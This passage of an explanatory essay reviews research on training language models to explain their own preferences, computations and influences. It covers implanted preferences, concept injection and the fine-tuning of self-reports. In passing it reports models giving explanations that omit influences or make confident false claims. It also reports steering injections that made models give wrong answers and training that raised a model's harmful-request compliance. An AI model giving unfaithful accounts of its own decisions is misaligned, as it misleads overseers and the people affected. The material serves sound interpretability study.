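Here *w* is the weight of an attribute and *x* is how much of it the option has. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 70 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and is choosing between two flats that are equal on the other three attributes. A dark flat with high ceilings might have 0.2 for light and 1 for ceilings, which gives 14 − 40 = −26. A brighter flat with lower ceilings might have 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 35 − 12 = 23, so Macbeth chooses the brighter one.

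The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute, without letting it make the choice first. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they were using was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

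The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves. They fine-tuned them on correct reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers used the weights they had intended as the correct answers, not the slightly different ones the models had learned. Those differences probably came from common sense, such as the idea that most people want a larger flat, and the researchers didn't want the models to improve just by reporting it.

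Plunkett and colleagues point out that this is close to the correlation of about 0.80 found in people choosing between homes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the human study calculated a correlation for each person, while this one pooled the attributes of all the characters. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. If a model had learned that Macbeth disliked high ceilings but tended to avoid negative numbers, it would have done better after seeing examples with many negative numbers.

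Because the study used characters, another possibility is that a model stored "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth while learning his choices, and later recalled it like any other fact about a character. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have given the models a disposition to report the preferences without introspection.

### Measurements inside the model

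Implanting a cause works only for behaviour that researchers have created. To get correct answers about a model's existing workings, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used measurements and experiments to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a particular feature? If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
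- What happens if we replace some of the model's activations? For example, they might take activations from "Rome is the capital of", insert them while the model processes "Paris is the capital of", and see whether "France" becomes "Italy".
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change if we removed a planted hint, such as "Hint: B"?

They left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to answer questions about it. They also trained other models on the same questions to see whether a model can explain itself better than other models can explain it. For features, the table gives a judge's rating, out of 100, of how well the description matched the reference. The other figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

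| Question and model to explain | Trained copy of the model | Different model with the same training | The model without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates a feature in Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Effect of replacing activations in Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9% |

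Training made a large difference in every case. Without it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it did so in about half. This error resembles that of the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings.

Sufficiently similar models share a model's advantage in describing its own features. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B did as well as its own copy, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. A much larger relative, with 70 billion weights, scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a converter between the two models' activations. The advantage seems to depend on whether a model can read activations in the format it receives.

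This can't explain the results for hints, because those questions were entirely in text. But a copy of Qwen may be able to work out silently how Qwen would answer without the hint, while Llama would have to predict a different model's answer. The comparison would be more informative with a model very similar to Qwen in place of Llama.

Even if the advantage depends only on similarity, it can save a lot of work, because the reference descriptions used for training are expensive to produce. With 0.8 percent of the training features, the Llama copy reached 71 percent of its final score, compared with 35 percent for Qwen. The reference descriptions are also sometimes wrong. The trained copy's descriptions were slightly better than the reference descriptions at predicting when a feature would be active, so training seems to have averaged out some of the errors, though it would not remove an error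 that most of the descriptions shared.

### Edited inputs

The hint questions rely on counterfactual tests, the most widely available source of correct answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used such tests to train models to explain themselves in their own words.

In one example, the model has to say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may instead answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" only if adding the word changed the answer.

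Cheah and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many explanations and becomes more likely to write the kind that earn a reward. The reward depended on whether the explanation mentioned the added word:

*reward = 1 if the word changed the answer and the explanation mentions it, or if neither is true; otherwise 0*

The added word changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half of the possible rewards.

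The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether a word had an effect and whether the explanation mentioned it. This correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If the models omitted words that had an effect and mentioned words that didn't equally often, these scores would mean that they were right about 77 and 70 percent of the time, respectively.

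They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision. The models learned this about as well or better, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when these models had to explain their answers, they often failed to mention the word or said that it had made no difference. Training a model to recognise an influence when asked doesn't ensure that its explanations will mention that influence.

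The evidence has problems. The researchers recorded which words mattered before training and did not update these records as the models changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' decisions moving towards the old records, not from better explanations. The researchers also tested the method on opinions from users, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but the paper gives the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, which looks like a mistake. Reinforcement learning also made explanations shorter, especially when the models judged that the added text had no effect. This avoids false claims but may leave readers with less to check.

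Karvonen and colleagues trained models on more varied material, taken from CHIVE's experiments with edited prompts. After a conversation, they asked the model whether a particular edit would have changed what it did, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times larger.

Claude Opus had investigated the small model's behaviour, so the training might have worked by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. The large Qwen model investigated itself. This is a more realistic test of how developers could train the most capable models, because no stronger model exists to investigate them.

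Both models improved substantially on behaviour they had not seen in training, and their final AUC scores were within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's. Opus had read the same conversations without any special training, so a company with access to a strong outside model could have got predictions of about the same quality by asking that model instead.

### Detecting injected concepts

Training can also make models much better at detecting concept injection. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 injected concepts. The training data also included examples with no injection, random patterns that the models should ignore, and prompts that suggested a concept other than the injected one.

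The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections of 121 new concepts, up from 7.9 percent before training. It correctly named the concept 71.2 percent of the time. The weakest of the seven models detected only 43.3 percent of injections, but no model reported an injection when there was none.

The models had learned to detect a particular kind of pattern rather than disturbances in general. The researchers made the training patterns by subtracting average activations, then tested Gemma 2 9B on patterns that served the same purpose but came from other methods. They scored how closely each new pattern's direction matched that of the training pattern, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Gemma detected between 89 and 96 percent of patterns that scored about 0.8 or higher, but at most 9 percent of those that scored below 0.3.

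Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it either. When the researchers injected patterns that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, the untrained Gemma gave that answer 14.1 percent of the time and the trained Gemma 39.6 percent. Training also made the other four models easier to steer. This was partly because strong injections often made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained ones fluently gave the wrong answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the training improved monitoring without giving the models any useful control.

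Training also damaged Gemma's other abilities. Its score on school maths problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, though weakening the changes to its weights by a tenth raised the score to 33.2 percent without reducing detection. The Qwen models lost less. Training also made Qwen 2.5 32B less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it complied with from 1 to 23 percent, even without an injection.

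*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that the usual yes-or-no question about whether a model detects an injected thought can be uninformative for smaller models. In Llama 3.1 8B without special training, injections made the model more inclined to say that it had detected a thought, but they increased its tendency to say that people can breathe underwater without equipment just as much. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was close to zero. A general bias towards "yes" therefore explained the apparent detection. An appendix presents the same figures as evidence of real detection, but that interpretation doesn't hold if the injection affected both questions equally.

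To avoid the bias, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, from 9.6 percent, about the same as guessing, to 60.6 percent. Larger models improved less. The 8-billion-weight model went from 16.8 to 28.3 percent.

Hahami and colleagues also had the models compare two injections and say which was stronger, a task the models had not been trained on. The small model's accuracy rose from 30.2 to at most 52.2 percent, which the researchers present as successful transfer. This is weak evidence that the model had learned to compare its own states, since guessing would give 50 percent. It reached 100 percent at its best combination of layer and strength, but its average shows that it was often no better than guessing at other combinations.

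### How far the training carries over

All this training is useful only if it also works on behaviour whose cause nobody has checked.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models to acknowledge in their written reasoning the hints that had affected their answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. The other studies also tested new situations, some much closer to the training than others.

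| What the model learned to do | What researchers then tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the one word that mattered most (Doi and colleagues) | Naming any number of important words | Success rose from 21.6% to 45.1% in the smaller model |
| Report implanted preferences (Plunkett and colleagues) | Reporting the preferences it already had for other characters | Correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o |
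| Mention an added word that mattered (Cheah and colleagues) | Mentioning a user's opinion that mattered | Correlation of 0.178 in Llama, with no similar effect in Qwen |
| Predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts (Karvonen and colleagues) | Predicting the effects of removing hints | Both models came close to Opus 4.8 or matched it |

The result for GPT-4o is encouraging because the researchers had not implanted the preferences it was reporting. GPT-4o mini improved similarly, from 0.40 to 0.70. But the models only had to weight five listed attributes, and they may have been able to guess many of their existing preferences from common sense. The study doesn't show that the same training would help a model explain a coding error.

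Training on hints can be especially narrow because the possible cause is always a hint. A model can learn to look for the hint and decide whether it mattered, but an ordinary question contains no such obvious candidate. CHIVE's training material covers many kinds of cause, which may be why it transferred better. The trained models improved on hints and also on conversations produced by Petri, an automated tool that tests models in risky situations. None of their training conversations came from Petri.

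Every question put to these models named the edit to consider, which most users can't do. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to explain behaviour in their own words, the large Qwen model got better at recognising when a hint had caused its answer, but the small one didn't. The large model's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for Opus. On the behaviour that CHIVE had found, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

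The training examples may be partly responsible. Experiments had established whether each edit changed the model's behaviour, but the written explanations were an investigator's interpretation of those experiments. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong. A model trained on them might learn to write like a good investigator without learning to find the cause of the behaviour.

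A rejected rental applicant would therefore do better to ask a model with this training whether it would have accepted her without the sentence about her move than to ask why it rejected her. But she can ask that only if she already suspects that the sentence affected the decision.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train leading models directly on their written reasoning, because this could encourage deception. They suggest that separately training models to report accurately on themselves might make their reasoning more faithful without this risk, but they have not tested the idea.

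### A learned theory or access to internal states

Sceptics can accept that training improves self-reports and still deny that it teaches models to consult their own states. The training may instead teach a model a theory of its usual behaviour, which another model could learn from the same examples.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model did, so there was no sign that either had privileged access to itself.

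This seems to conflict with the large advantage Li and colleagues found when Qwen predicted the effect of removing a hint, but a difference between the tasks may explain why. Qwen only had to work out its next token in a multiple-choice test, which it might do silently. CHIVE's questions were about behaviour in longer responses, such as a misleading explanation of some code. A model can't easily work out a whole response before answering yes or no, so it may have to rely on general knowledge.

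In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues provide some evidence against the theory that models trained to explain themselves merely memorise a description of their behaviour. They studied models whose behaviour changed during training and found that the models' explanations could follow the new behaviour even when the explanations they were trained on stayed fixed.

In a controlled version of the experiment, the researchers kept updating the training explanations so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were random alternatives. When at least 70 percent agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60 percent or less, they matched neither well. Training can therefore work despite a fair number of wrong explanations, which makes rough sources of ground truth more useful. But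 this version doesn't show that the model was consulting its internal states. Most of the examples described its current behaviour, so it could have used them to keep updating a theory of how it behaves.

Supporters of this training can reply that a reliable theory may be all that people need. If a model correctly reports that it marks down applicants who have recently moved from abroad, a regulator can act on the report regardless of how the model came to know this. *Position* adopts such a standard, under which a model's self-description should be consistent with its behaviour across many inputs. A model that says it would refuse one request but not another meets the standard if it behaves that way.

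Developers can also make a model's explanation true by changing the model's behaviour instead of the explanation. If the model says that it ignores where applicants come from but doesn't, they can train it to ignore this information. For the applicant, that is better than an accurate report of discrimination. Developers would still need to test the model on new applications, since it might follow its stated rule only in cases like those it was trained on.

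The reply works better for regulators and developers, who mostly want to know how a model behaves in general, than for someone asking about a single decision with an unusual cause. If a model always gives low income as the reason for a rejection, its explanation is false for the few applicants it rejected because it misread a date, and those applicants could most easily get the decision reversed.

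### Telling a theory from access

An experiment to separate the two should therefore concentrate on decisions with unusual causes. Researchers could collect rejections in which counterfactual tests ruled out the model's usual reason, then ask both the model and a near-twin with the same training to explain them. Equally good explanations would suggest that both were using a theory. If the model did better, researchers would still have to check that it hadn't just rehearsed the decision with and without the possible cause.

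A stronger test would temporarily change what drives the model's choices, so that no theory learned in training could predict it. Researchers could take the characters Plunkett and colleagues used, find an activation pattern that makes Macbeth prefer high ceilings, and inject it on a random half of the runs. They would ask the model to choose a flat on some runs and to report the weight given to each feature on others. A model relying on a theory should report the same dislike of high ceilings every time, while a model with access to what is driving its choices should report a positive weight only when the pattern is injected.

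The pattern might also change the reported number directly, without the model detecting anything about how it makes choices. To rule this out, the researchers would need comparison patterns that make the model describe high ceilings more favourably but don't affect which flat it picks. If those patterns changed the reports too, the reports would only reflect what the injection had made the model more likely to say. Reports that changed only when the choices did would be much better evidence that the model has access to how it makes choices.

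The result would also affect how companies build such systems. If a theory explains everything that training achieves, they could leave the model that makes decisions unchanged and train a separate one to explain it, which would avoid the kind of damage that detection training did to Gemma. If access makes a difference, the model that made the decision would have to explain it while it still had access to the information about that decision.
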